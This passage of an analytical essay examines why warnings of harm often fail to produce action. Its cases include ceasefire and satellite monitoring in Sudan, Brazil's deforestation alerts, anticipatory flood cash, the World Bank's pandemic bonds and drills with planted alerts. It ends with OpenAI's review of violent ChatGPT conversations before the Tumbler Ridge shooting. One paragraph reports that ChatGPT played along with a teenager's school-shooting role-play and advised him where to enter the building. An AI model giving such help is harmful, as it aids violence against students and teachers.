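Recording still had practical value. The monitors helped to arrange local truces so that crews could repair water pipes and power lines near the front, and watched while they worked. Their regular, neutral reports also made it harder for either side to deny that it had fired, and let outsiders see whether a new truce was holding. These benefits depended on people wanting to use the information. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the monitors could record the rise in shelling but had no way to prevent the invasion.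 The mission also needed the consent of the states it monitored, and it closed after Russia blocked an extension of its mandate.

### Whether being watched deters attackers

Human rights groups have hoped that monitoring could itself be a response, because attackers who know they are being watched might hold back. In 2007 Amnesty International started Eyes on Darfur, which put satellite images of 12 vulnerable villages online. Nobody had attacked the villages yet, but they lay near water or other resources. The project was meant to show the Sudanese government that there would be hard evidence of any abuses, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Satellites Aid Darfur Human-Rights Efforts* (2007).

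The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney co-founded, applied the same idea to the border between Sudan and what is now South Sudan. It began in December 2010 to help prevent a return to full-scale civil war. iRevolutions' *Will Using ‘Live’ Satellite Imagery to Prevent War in the Sudan Actually* (2010) raised two doubts at the launch. People on the ground could not see the satellites, so they might not feel watched, and analysts might mistake armed herders guarding their cattle for raiders. In May 2011 Sudanese forces seized Abyei, on that border, and fighting spread to the Sudanese state of South Kordofan the next month. The satellites did not deter those attacks, though nobody can say whether there would have been more without them.

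In *Monitoring conflict to deter violence*, Gordon assessed, among other things, whether Amnesty's satellite monitoring of villages in Darfur, the first such intervention by a human rights organisation, had reduced violence. This requires comparing monitored villages with similar unmonitored ones, which is difficult because Amnesty picked villages that were in danger. More attacks there than elsewhere would not prove that monitoring had failed. Attackers might also move to the next village, which would make the monitored one look safer without saving anyone. A government could even retaliate against villages that it suspected of helping foreigners.

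A dozen villages is also a small sample. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten similar villages is attacked during the study and that satellites deter nobody. The chance that all 12 monitored villages escape attack would be 0.9¹², or about 28%, so finding no attacks would be weak evidence of deterrence. This calculation treats each village as independent, although a single offensive can hit several neighbouring villages.

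Deterrence depends on punishment as well as detection. A commander's expected punishment is roughly the chance that he is identified, times the chance that he is then punished, times the severity of the punishment. If monitoring raises the chance of identification from 20% to 80%, but only one identified commander in a hundred is punished, his risk of punishment rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, both low enough that he may reasonably ignore them.

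El Fasher fits this pattern. RSF fighters filmed themselves killing people and circulated the videos, which suggests they had little fear of being identified. The RSF did arrest one notorious commander after footage of his killings spread, but the UN mission received no information about a trial. However, a member of a civil society group told OIOS that armed groups were afraid of international courts. That may be true of some commanders, and deterrence could still work where arrests are likely.

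Monitoring has a stronger record of providing evidence than of prompting action. At a former children's hospital in El Fasher, survivors told the UN mission that they had heard a mass shooting and later had to bury dozens of bodies. Satellite images from the following days showed freshly disturbed earth and objects consistent with bodies beside the building. By late November the Yale lab had identified at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains in and around the city, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). The clusters do not give a death toll, but they make it much harder to deny the killings outright. The mission also used the warnings the RSF had ignored as part of its evidence that the RSF acted with knowledge and intent.

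Old images can be useful too. *Sudan* (Card, Plasmati and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 40,000 square kilometres of archived satellite images with over 2,000 published incident reports to reconstruct the fighting of 2011 and 2012. Courts may need such records for a long time. In October 2025, less than three weeks before El Fasher fell, the International Criminal Court convicted a militia leader of crimes committed in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. Evidence that arrives that late can help punish the people responsible, but it can't protect their victims.

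### Unpersuaded or unwilling

Scholars and campaigners disagree about why leaders fail to act on warnings of mass violence. One view is that the warnings don't convince them. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask when a warning changes a policymaker's attention, beliefs and actions. Their book covers Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and compares warnings from analysts and diplomats with those from journalists and charities. In their account, persuasion depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the policymaker and the person giving the warning. Faculti's *Warning about War* describes the book as a challenge to accounts that blame closed minds and a lack of political will.

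At the outset, Meyer found it puzzling that leaders would ignore every warning if warnings were really as plentiful, clear and timely as critics claim. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* reports that he suspected researchers exaggerate the quality of the warnings and underestimate how hard it is to know whom to believe.

The other view is that leaders understand the warning but are unwilling to accept the burdens of a response. Foreign Policy's *Satellite Surveillance Can Trace Atrocities but Not Stop Them* (2020) notes that the United States and Europe did little to stop the killing in Darfur, even though it was a famous cause in the 2000s. A lack of information cannot explain their inaction. But leaders who decide against acting because of these burdens aren't always wrong. An intervention can fail, kill civilians or draw other countries into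 the war, and a government also has duties to the soldiers it sends.

In the rule for acting on an alarm, p × e × L > C, a better warning raises only p, the probability of the harm. But unwilling leaders doubt that acting will work (e), give little weight to foreign lives (L) or find the cost (C) too high. If a leader already puts the danger at 50%, becoming certain would only double the left side of the inequality, since p cannot exceed 1. If C is three times the left side, even a perfect warning will not change the decision. Those who want action must then find a response that works better or has a lower C, or make inaction worse for the leader.

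Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If leaders are unpersuaded | If leaders are unwilling | El Fasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | They doubt or overlook the danger | They accept the danger and weigh the costs | Britain had a warning of possible genocide and chose an option on budget grounds |
| Cheap precautions | Leaders neglect these too | Leaders take these and avoid the expensive ones | Britain brought forward £10 million in aid in early October 2025 |
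| A clearer warning arrives | Policy changes | Policy stays the same | No effective protection followed the report on the earth walls |
| Acting becomes cheaper, or inaction more costly | Policy stays the same | Policy changes | Britain did more after the massacre, which fits both explanations |

The massacre fits both explanations because it embarrassed governments and removed any remaining doubt about the danger. On the other three tests, El Fasher supports unwillingness more than disbelief, at least in Britain's case. By late 2025 the warnings were timely and specific, and the Security Council had no reason to distrust its own warnings. That does not refute Meyer and colleagues, whose cases include crises that developed much faster. A fair test would need many warnings, including warnings of massacres that never happened, with a record of what leaders believed and what they would have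 had to give up for each response.

Even then the two explanations would overlap, because people who do not want to act have a motive to stay unconvinced. A government that accepts there is a serious risk of genocide also takes on a duty to help prevent it, which the UN mission's chair called a "heightened obligation" (UN News, 2026). Asking for more certainty is an easy way to postpone both the duty and the expense. The request may still be sincere. It helps to ask what further evidence would be enough, because an official who is really in doubt can usually describe it.

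### Who pays, and who must explain a refusal

A plan to protect people should state who stands to lose from each response. In peacekeeping, the Security Council decides on the mandate, but the countries that supply the troops take the casualties, and a soldier who opens fire risks a trial. Each of them may behave reasonably and still leave civilians unprotected. An auditor can ask who would pay for a likely response, who could be hurt, who would lose an ally and who would be blamed if it went wrong. The auditor should then ask what happens to the same people if they do nothing. If they stand to lose only by acting, the regime can shift some of the burden, for example by paying for emergency responses from a central fund or by protecting soldiers who follow the rules on force in good faith.

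Refusals also need an explanation that someone outside the decision can read. OIOS proposed that missions report to headquarters whenever a contingent disobeyed an order about protecting civilians, and its draft would have required regular reports to the Security Council on the outcome. The peacekeeping departments objected that the Council was probably the wrong place to discuss such cases. In the final version, the Secretary-General "may consider" informing the Council if the problem is serious or systemic. The softer wording spares troop-contributing countries some embarrassment, which matters to the UN because it relies on them to volunteer troops. But it also removes much of the pressure the reports were meant to create.

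Some reasons for refusing have to stay secret, such as the weakness of a military unit or the name of a source, but a parliamentary committee or an inspector can read the explanation in private. The explanation should record who refused, which options they turned down, and whether they doubted the warning, thought the response would fail or found it too expensive. In Britain, the public learnt about the choice among the 2024 options only through ICAI's review and the press, when El Fasher was days from falling or had already fallen.

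## Committing to a response in advance and testing it

Authorities often wait until a warning arrives to work out who should respond and who should pay. By then they have little time, and each has reasons to leave the response to someone else. A committed response is a plan that settles these questions in advance, so that a detection leads to action unless a named person decides against it.

### Six parts of a committed response

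| Part | What the plan specifies | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The evidence that starts the response | In 2011, the left-to-die boat seemed less urgent because its engine was running |
| Named decision-maker | The post that must decide, and its substitute | Each authority could regard that boat as somebody else's responsibility |
| Deadline | The time by which that person must decide | Greece left Frontex's offers of a flight unanswered for hours |
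| Default action | What staff do if nobody has decided by then | Greek silence had the same effect as a refusal |
| Reserved resources | The people, equipment and money set aside | Dover had no spare officer on the night of the Channel sinking |
| Recorded refusal | Who decided not to act, and why | The public learnt too late why Britain had chosen its least ambitious option for Sudan |

The default action matters most when the decision-maker is asleep, overloaded or reluctant. Most regimes already default to doing nothing, although nobody may have chosen this. A planner who replaces that default should pick an action that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as a phone call or a surveillance flight, because nobody will have examined the case yet. The action must also be lawful without further permission.

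A decision-maker can still refuse to carry out a response committed to in advance, but must do so deliberately and give a written reason. In most regimes, by contrast, a warning can lapse without anyone doing anything.

### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

Brazil has linked detection to action on an unusually large scale. In 2004 its space research institute introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images of the same area over time and issues an alert with coordinates where forest has disappeared. The alerts go to Ibama, the federal environmental agency, whose officers can visit the site, fine the people responsible, impose an embargo on economic use of the land, and seize or destroy equipment. Brazil collects few of its environmental fines, but confiscating a tractor imposes an immediate loss. Officers need to arrive quickly to do this because the tractors are usually moved once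 the clearing is finished.

It is hard to measure whether this works, because officers go where people are clearing forest. Places with many fines therefore tend to have a lot of deforestation, and a simple comparison makes enforcement look useless. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover to get around this problem. DETER could not detect clearing through clouds, so cloudy municipalities had fewer alerts and fewer visits from officers, whether or not people there were clearing forest.

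The three economists studied 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. They had no records of where officers went, so they counted deforestation fines instead. They adjusted for rain and temperature, which could affect both cloud cover and forest clearing, and took their deforestation figures from a separate annual survey with sharper images. A 10-percentage-point increase in cloud cover reduced the number of fines by 5.6%, and people cleared more forest the following year in places where clouds had kept officers away.

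They estimate that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half reduces a municipality's deforestation by 25% on average. Their standard error implies a range from roughly 2% to 48%, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. They also simulated 2007 to 2016 with no monitoring or enforcement, and got 338,000 square kilometres of cleared forest instead of the 69,500 that Brazil actually lost. The simulated figure is less reliable because it extrapolates to conditions well outside the data.

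Assunção and colleagues could not tell whether enforcement worked by frightening people or by taking away their machines. Either way, the benefit came from officers acting on the alerts, so the study gives no reason to expect alerts alone to save forest.

### The share of clearings that led to action

Brazil's more recent record shows that alerts achieve little when few officers follow them up. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping project, reports in its *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026) that the area cleared in the Amazon each year rose from about 773,000 hectares in 2019 to 1.25 million in 2022, although the satellites were still working. The government of the time had named 11 municipalities as priorities, yet inspectors followed up only 3% of the 22,583 alerts there, according to Brasil de Fato. The alerts they followed up covered 12% of the deforested area, so inspectors seem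 to have concentrated on large clearings. This was a sensible use of scarce staff, but it left 88% of the area uninspected.

Enforcement then recovered. Ibama issued 81% more violation notices for damage to vegetation in the Amazon from 2023 to 2025 than in the previous three years, according to the Brazilian government (2025), and the area cleared fell to about 289,000 hectares in 2025. Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation declines as Brazil reduces forest loss nationwide* (2026) quotes a MapBiomas researcher who credited stronger enforcement, better satellite monitoring and buyers' demand for sustainable products. We can't tell from the timing alone how much each of these contributed.

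The share of cleared land with either a permit or an enforcement action also rose, from 5% for 2019 to 65% for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The later figure gives officials up to seven years to deal with an old clearing and counts permits, which are not responses, so the rise does not mean that the response rate improved thirteenfold. Enforcement actions alone covered 42% of the area. If authorised clearings are excluded, MapBiomas' figures imply that officials acted on half of the remaining 7.7 million hectares, but don't show whether they acted in time to stop any of the clearing.

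A better measure tracks how many detections reach each step of the response. São Paulo's state environment department, SEMIL (2026), reports that its monitoring identified more than 2,700 changes in vegetation from 2023 to 2025. Officers inspected 89% of them and issued penalties for 47% of those they inspected, so about 42% of detections led to a penalty. The target for penalties should be below 100%, because some of the changes were presumably legal. Since inspectors reach most sites, anyone looking for lost cases should start with the inspected sites that drew no penalty.

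### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster, when donors can see the damage. In forecast-based aid, also called anticipatory action, agencies agree in advance on the funding and the trigger for releasing it, then pay people before the disaster arrives.

The UN's World Food Programme used a plan agreed in advance to respond to flooding in Bangladesh in July 2020. According to the Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, the plan had decision rules based on local and global flood models, a registry of vulnerable households and a list of actions to take once the trigger was met. A UN emergency fund had already arranged the finance. Cash payments of $53 reached about 145,000 people, 100 days earlier than in the agency's response to the 2019 floods, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory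 cash transfers*.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) evaluated the scheme in *The importance of being early?*. The money went out five days before the flood peak. Households that received it lost fewer assets and were better off both during the flood and three months later. According to a summary of *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), an earlier version of the study, recipients also avoided costly borrowing. The effect on food was modest, with adults 7% and children 4% more likely to be eating better after three months.

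Pople and colleagues compared households that received the cash with households that missed out because the flood came so quickly that administrative problems disrupted the roll-out. This was not a randomised trial, so their estimate could be wrong if the two groups differed in other ways. Because the comparison households got nothing, the study also cannot separate the benefit of early payment from the benefit of the cash itself.

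*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal in which some people received cash within days of a flood and others received the same amount months later. Early payment led to overall gains in food security and psychological well-being, not just the same benefits sooner. However, paying quickly may leave an agency less time to find the households that need help most. ALNAP's *Impact evaluation of anticipatory action in Nepal* describes this trade-off between speed and precise targeting as still needing better evidence.

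### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank also tried to arrange money in advance, but chose a trigger that was slow to act. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 in West Africa, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to pay poor countries quickly when an outbreak spread. Part of the money came from bonds sold to investors in 2017. The investors received interest, and would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

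- at least 250 cases in total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries, confirmed by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide

The waiting period alone ruled out a payment for COVID-19 before late March 2020. The growth condition caused further delay. Cases first grew fast enough in the week beginning 31 March, but AIR Worldwide needed data from the following week to confirm this. It announced on 17 April that the outbreak met every condition, and the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries on 27 April. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) criticizes the facility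 for making countries wait until mid-May for payouts, when investors had already received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February. The last transfers were complete by 30 September.

The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met, which would mean the money came early for them. But reported cases are a poor guide where few people can get a test, and preparation does most good well before an outbreak has killed 250 people in poorer countries. Several of the bonds' conditions could be met only after damage had happened, unlike the Bangladeshi trigger, which was a forecast of damage.

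Press reports were already warning in 2019, before COVID-19, that real outbreaks might rarely satisfy the bonds' formula, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *World Bank's pandemic bonds proving problematic*. The bonds' automatic trigger released nothing that year for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the facility's steering body released $50 million towards it from a separate cash window that it could use at its own discretion.

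The bonds did better as insurance, since donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the countries received nearly twice that. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, still thought them needlessly complicated, "like me insuring my toaster". Nobody needs to insure a loss they can easily pay for, and the donors could have held the money themselves. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argues for keeping the format and correcting the trigger. That would solve the timing problem but not address Summers's objection. The bonds expired in July 2020, and the World Bank did not renew them.

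### Objections to committed responses

The bonds show the danger of a rigid trigger. A trigger covers the emergencies its designers imagined, and staff may treat anything below it as outside their responsibility. One remedy is to make the trigger a minimum, so that meeting it starts the response but a decision-maker may also act earlier. The facility's cash window worked this way. Planners can also test a proposed trigger against past emergencies, noting when it would have been met, and repeat the test at fixed review dates. These reviews are useful only if someone can change the trigger afterwards, which is harder when the commitment is binding. The World Bank's contract with investors secured money that donors might otherwise have diverted, but it also meant the Bank could not simply relax the conditions after the Ebola outbreak.

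False alarms matter less when the response helps people even if no flood comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment before a flood is worth $30 more to a household than the same payment months later, and that paying a household that isn't flooded wastes $10 compared with the best other use of the money. Paying early is then worthwhile if the chance of a flood exceeds 10 / (30 + 10), or 25%, so the agency can do good even if most of its early payments are false alarms. If a false alarm wasted $90, the chance would have to exceed 75%.

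Graded responses reduce the harm from false alarms where the full response is severe. Ibama now imposes some embargoes remotely. Staff compare satellite data on deforestation with existing permits and embargoes, and issue an embargo if the clearing appears illegal, according to a presentation by Agostinho, the agency's president. This comes close to a default action, since no officer has to travel first. In a reply to a Senate subcommittee, Ibama defended such embargoes as precautionary measures rather than punishments. Fines and confiscation can wait for stronger evidence. Even a precautionary embargo costs a farmer income if a valid permit is missing from the database, so farmers need a quick way to appeal.

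People can also game a trigger. DETER's original images had a resolution of 250 metres, so anyone who knew this could try to avoid detection by clearing forest in smaller patches. Officials who would have to respond are tempted to delay or dispute the evidence, so it helps if somebody else controls the trigger. In Brazil the space institute issues the alerts and Ibama responds to them, and the World Bank relied on an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, which used data from the World Health Organization. But outside control protects only the measurement. The World Bank's bonds paid out late even though AIR Worldwide applied their conditions correctly.

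The hardest objection to answer is that governments drop commitments when they become expensive. In 2019 Brazil's government planned to halve the budget for environmental monitoring and enforcement. Climate Policy Initiative's *O Brasil sabe como deter o desmatamento na Amazônia* (2019) estimated that this could raise deforestation in the Amazon by 45%. No trigger can prevent such a cut, and AI developers' safety frameworks carry a similar risk because the companies can rewrite them. Money held by an outside fund is harder to withdraw than money in an annual budget. Courts can also enforce commitments. Ibama told the Senate subcommittee that its measures were part of complying with Supreme Court rulings that set strict targets for combating deforestation. Even without a fund or a court, publishing a commitment lets people see when it is abandoned, which makes abandoning it politically harder.

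### Measuring the response rate

A hypothetical monitoring system produces 1,000 alerts in a month. Under its rules, every alert above the threshold must have an owner within an hour and then a decision before a deadline.

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | |
| Above the threshold | 60 | 6% |
| Given an owner within an hour | 45 | 75% |
| Decided in time | 30 | 67% |
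| Acted on | 24 | 80% |

The 6% is not a failure rate, because a threshold is supposed to remove most alerts. The response rate starts from the 60 alerts that called for a decision:

24 / 60 = 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.80 = 40%

The decision is the weakest step. The regime loses 15 of the 45 cases that reach it, compared with 15 of the 60 that need an owner. A manager who counted only lost cases would miss this difference. Raising the success rate of the decision step to 90% would increase the number of responses from 24 to about 32. Raising the rate for finding owners to 90% instead would give about 29, and doing so for carrying out decisions would give only 27.

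A count of detections shows none of this. Suppose the regime buys better sensors and gets 2,000 alerts the next month, 120 of them above the threshold, but has no additional staff. It still acts on 24, so its response rate halves to 20%, yet it can truthfully state in its annual report that detections have doubled.

The six cases that someone decided in time but nobody acted on could be successes or failures. If the decision-maker refused all six for good reasons and recorded them, the regime handled 30 of the 60 cases properly. If the decision was to act but no vehicle was available, it handled only 24 properly. The table looks the same either way, which is another reason to record refusals. The regime should also report its slowest cases, because an average delay of 40 minutes can hide a few that waited all night.

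### Drills with planted alerts

If real emergencies are too rare to measure a response rate, a tester can plant alerts, which are fictional cases that look real to the staff who receive them. The planted case should enter at the sensor or the phone line, because a case handed straight to the decision-maker skips the steps where warnings often get lost. The tester records when each person received the alert and what they did, then stops the drill just before anything harmful happens, such as a police raid. Someone on duty must know about the drill and be able to end it at once if a real emergency comes in.

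Drills should be held at inconvenient times. A drill at 11 on a Tuesday morning tests the regime under favourable conditions. One at 4 a.m. on a public holiday, with the usual decision-maker on leave, also tests the substitute and the default action.

A few drills can reveal a broken phone number, but they can't precisely measure how often staff respond in time. If staff respond in time to 12 of 20 planted alerts, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Testers should therefore keep planting alerts throughout the year and pool the results.

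Planted alerts may also reduce alarm fatigue. The reviewer who would see a real attack planner about once every 130 working days could see a planted one every week, which would give her a reason to keep reading carefully. But staff who suspect a drill may dismiss a real case. They should treat every alert as real until the tester says otherwise, and the fictional cases should vary enough that nobody learns to recognise them.

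Monitoring for machine-learning software seems to be rarely tested under real working conditions. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 78 publications that presented a method or tool for such monitoring. They found no formal evaluation for 45 of them, and only nine had evaluated the monitoring in live use. They also found that detection was largely automated, while investigation and response still depended heavily on people. Testing the software alone would therefore miss much of what determines whether a problem gets fixed.

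### Dismissed cases and outside audits

In the worked example, nobody looked at the 940 alerts below the threshold. If 2% of them were real, the regime missed about 19 events there, almost as many as the 24 cases it acted on. The only way to find out is to draw a random sample of dismissed alerts and investigate them fully. The reviewer should not know how colleagues classified each case, and the sample should include some alerts that staff escalated, so that she cannot guess.

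The sample has to be fairly large. If 20 of the 940 are real cases, a random sample of 100 misses all of them about 10% of the time, while a sample of 300 almost never does. An organisation with less time can take more of its sample from just below the threshold, where errors are most likely, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total.

An organisation that reviews a sample of its own decisions may be tempted to excuse them, so an outside auditor should repeat part of the review. The auditor needs the full log of alerts and the right to choose which to examine. If the organisation picks the cases, it will tend to pick those with complete files and leave out the warnings that nobody was responsible for handling.

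MapBiomas is not part of the Brazilian agencies it checks, but it can match cleared areas with permits, fines and embargoes because the data are public. The researchers who found the 3% inspection rate did much the same. Most regimes cannot publish as much because they handle personal or military information. They need an inspector with confidential access, such as the one the Cranston Inquiry wanted for the British coastguard, who publishes response rates but not the individual cases. An organisation can ignore the inspector's findings as easily as any other warning, so the rules should name who must answer each finding and by when.

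## Monitoring AI users: violent conversations and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Companies that run chatbots can read what their users write, so they may learn of a planned attack before anyone else does. In June 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, banned a Canadian teenager's account over violent conversations. It also considered a referral, meaning a report about a user to the police or another outside body, but decided that the case fell below its threshold and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia.

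### OpenAI's review process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a call to the police:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and software that matches files against known ones.
2. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on.
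3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, which may include closing the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm receive a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

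OpenAI tells no one but the user about most bans for violence, so a person can lose an account for planning violence without anyone else outside the company knowing. OpenAI sets no public deadline for deciding on a referral and does not say which position makes the decision. It published this description of its process in April 2026, so the description is weak evidence of what its staff did in June 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that an earlier OpenAI post described the same core steps: a flag, a human review and a possible report to the police.

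### The ban, the second account and the attack

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company to contact the police, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. She later opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the shooting.

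Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother there, then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and a teaching assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

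OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. Later that month, the Canadian government summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. In a letter after the meeting to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, the company disclosed the second account and said it would refer the first to the police if it discovered that account today, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

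Much of the public argument mixes facts that OpenAI accepts with claims that no court has tested. Jung (2026) separates some of these facts and claims in an *AI & LAW* column for the Korean outlet iNews24, and the table adds others.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged and banned the account, considered a referral and made none | OpenAI admits it |
| The shooter opened a second account after the ban | OpenAI admits it |
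| About a dozen employees debated a referral | The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources |
| The safety team recommended telling the police and company leaders overruled it | The plaintiffs allege it, and press reports partly support it; OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision |
| ChatGPT gave the shooter harmful advice | *Mother Jones* reports it from her conversations; the plaintiffs allege it |
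| A referral would have prevented the attack | The plaintiffs allege it; nobody has shown it |

The ban was a response, because it was meant to deny a tool to someone who might use it for violence, but the user got around it with a second account. It is harder to say whether the lack of a referral was a response gap. OpenAI says its rules did not call for a referral. The chats would show whether the reviewers applied those rules sensibly, and the internal records would show whether anyone wrote down the reasons at the time.

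### Target, means and timing

In February 2026 OpenAI said it referred users to law enforcement when a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It had found no credible or imminent planning in the Tumbler Ridge suspect's case, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

The company still uses the phrase "imminent and credible" but has since changed how it interprets it. Its protocols now allow for users who may be dangerous even if they do not discuss the target, means or timing of an attack with ChatGPT. This suggests reviewers previously gave a lot of weight to those three details, though OpenAI has not published the old criteria or said whether a case needed all three.

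A rule that requires a user to mention a target, a means and a time misses most people who are planning an attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software has flagged conversations from 10 planners and 100,000 harmless users, such as crime writers. Half of the planners mention a target, half mention a means and a fifth mention a time, each independently of the others. Among the harmless users, 10% mention a target, 10% a means and 2% a time.

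| Rule for referral | Share of planners referred | Planners referred | Harmless users referred | Harmless users per planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three details | 5% | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| At least two details | 35% | 3.5 | 1,360 | about 390 |

The looser rule catches seven times as many planners but refers 68 times as many harmless people. Experienced reviewers should do better than either rule because they can consider tone, persistence and signs of real preparation, but they still face some trade-off between missing planners and referring harmless people.

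Judging threats by imminence creates a separate problem. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. A rescue coordination centre that is unsure about a boat can call it again in an hour, but a company that bans a user usually stops seeing what that person writes. Its decision at the time of the ban is therefore likely to be its last, so reviewers should give much more weight to how likely the person is to attack at all than to how soon.

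OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is useful, but OpenAI already knew about the shooting when it said this. The statement does not show that OpenAI's reviewers, without that knowledge, would now pick out the same conversations from thousands of others.

### From 15 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

According to Mint's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI made about 15 to 30 referrals a year before the change. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. User growth can hardly explain a rise of that size, so OpenAI has probably lowered its threshold in practice, improved its detection, or both.

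Even the new figure is far smaller than the number of reports the company makes about child abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline from January to June 2026.

| Count | Period | Number | Who decides that OpenAI must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to the police, as reported | A typical earlier year | 15–30 | OpenAI |
| Referrals to the police, by OpenAI's count | July–September 2026 | More than 200 | OpenAI |
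| CyberTipline reports | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | US law, once the company knows of the material |
| Emergency requests for data from authorities | January–June 2026 | 28 | The authorities ask and OpenAI assesses the request |

OpenAI files around 300 times as many child safety reports per quarter as police referrals. This ratio is a poor measure of how seriously it takes violence, because the two kinds of report require different judgments. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, so a reviewer who identifies one has little left to predict, whereas a violent conversation is often legal and the reviewer has to judge what its author will do. OpenAI also notes that it may file several CyberTipline reports about one user or one image, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports.

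The earlier referral figure also comes from anonymous sources and may not cover the same kinds of case as the later one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), an article on a small website, points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no way to check its total. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how many of the 200 people were dangerous, how many received a police visit, or how many dangerous users OpenAI dismissed. The count also includes referrals that police don't act on. If officers in a small town receive a vague report from a foreign company and file it away, the count rises but the danger is unchanged.

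### The case for earlier reports

Families of the victims, British Columbia's government and some OpenAI staff argue that the company should have reported more users, and sooner. Their case rests partly on concerns that staff had months before the shooting. According to Mint, staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to work out referral criteria from about 10 cases. The investigations team, which dealt with such conversations every day, thought the threshold was too high and wanted the company to make far more referrals.

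In one case, a teenager in Texas used ChatGPT after school to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates, in sessions that lasted for hours. He uploaded photographs of himself with a gun, a map of his school and pictures of students he imagined killing. ChatGPT reportedly played along and advised him where to enter the building. OpenAI's leaders decided against a referral, although the company had reported a student in Tennessee who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. The Texas teenager's uploads showed a place, a possible weapon and possible victims, which is a lot of evidence even if he described it all as fantasy.

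Earlier reporting can also bring together evidence held by different organisations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the RCMP knew about mental health concerns at the home, while OpenAI knew about the violent conversations. Castanet also describes a simulated shopping mall massacre on Roblox, an online gaming platform, that reports linked to Van Rootselaar. Each piece of evidence may have looked inconclusive alone. A referral from OpenAI in June 2025 might have led an officer who knew the address to take the next call from it more seriously.

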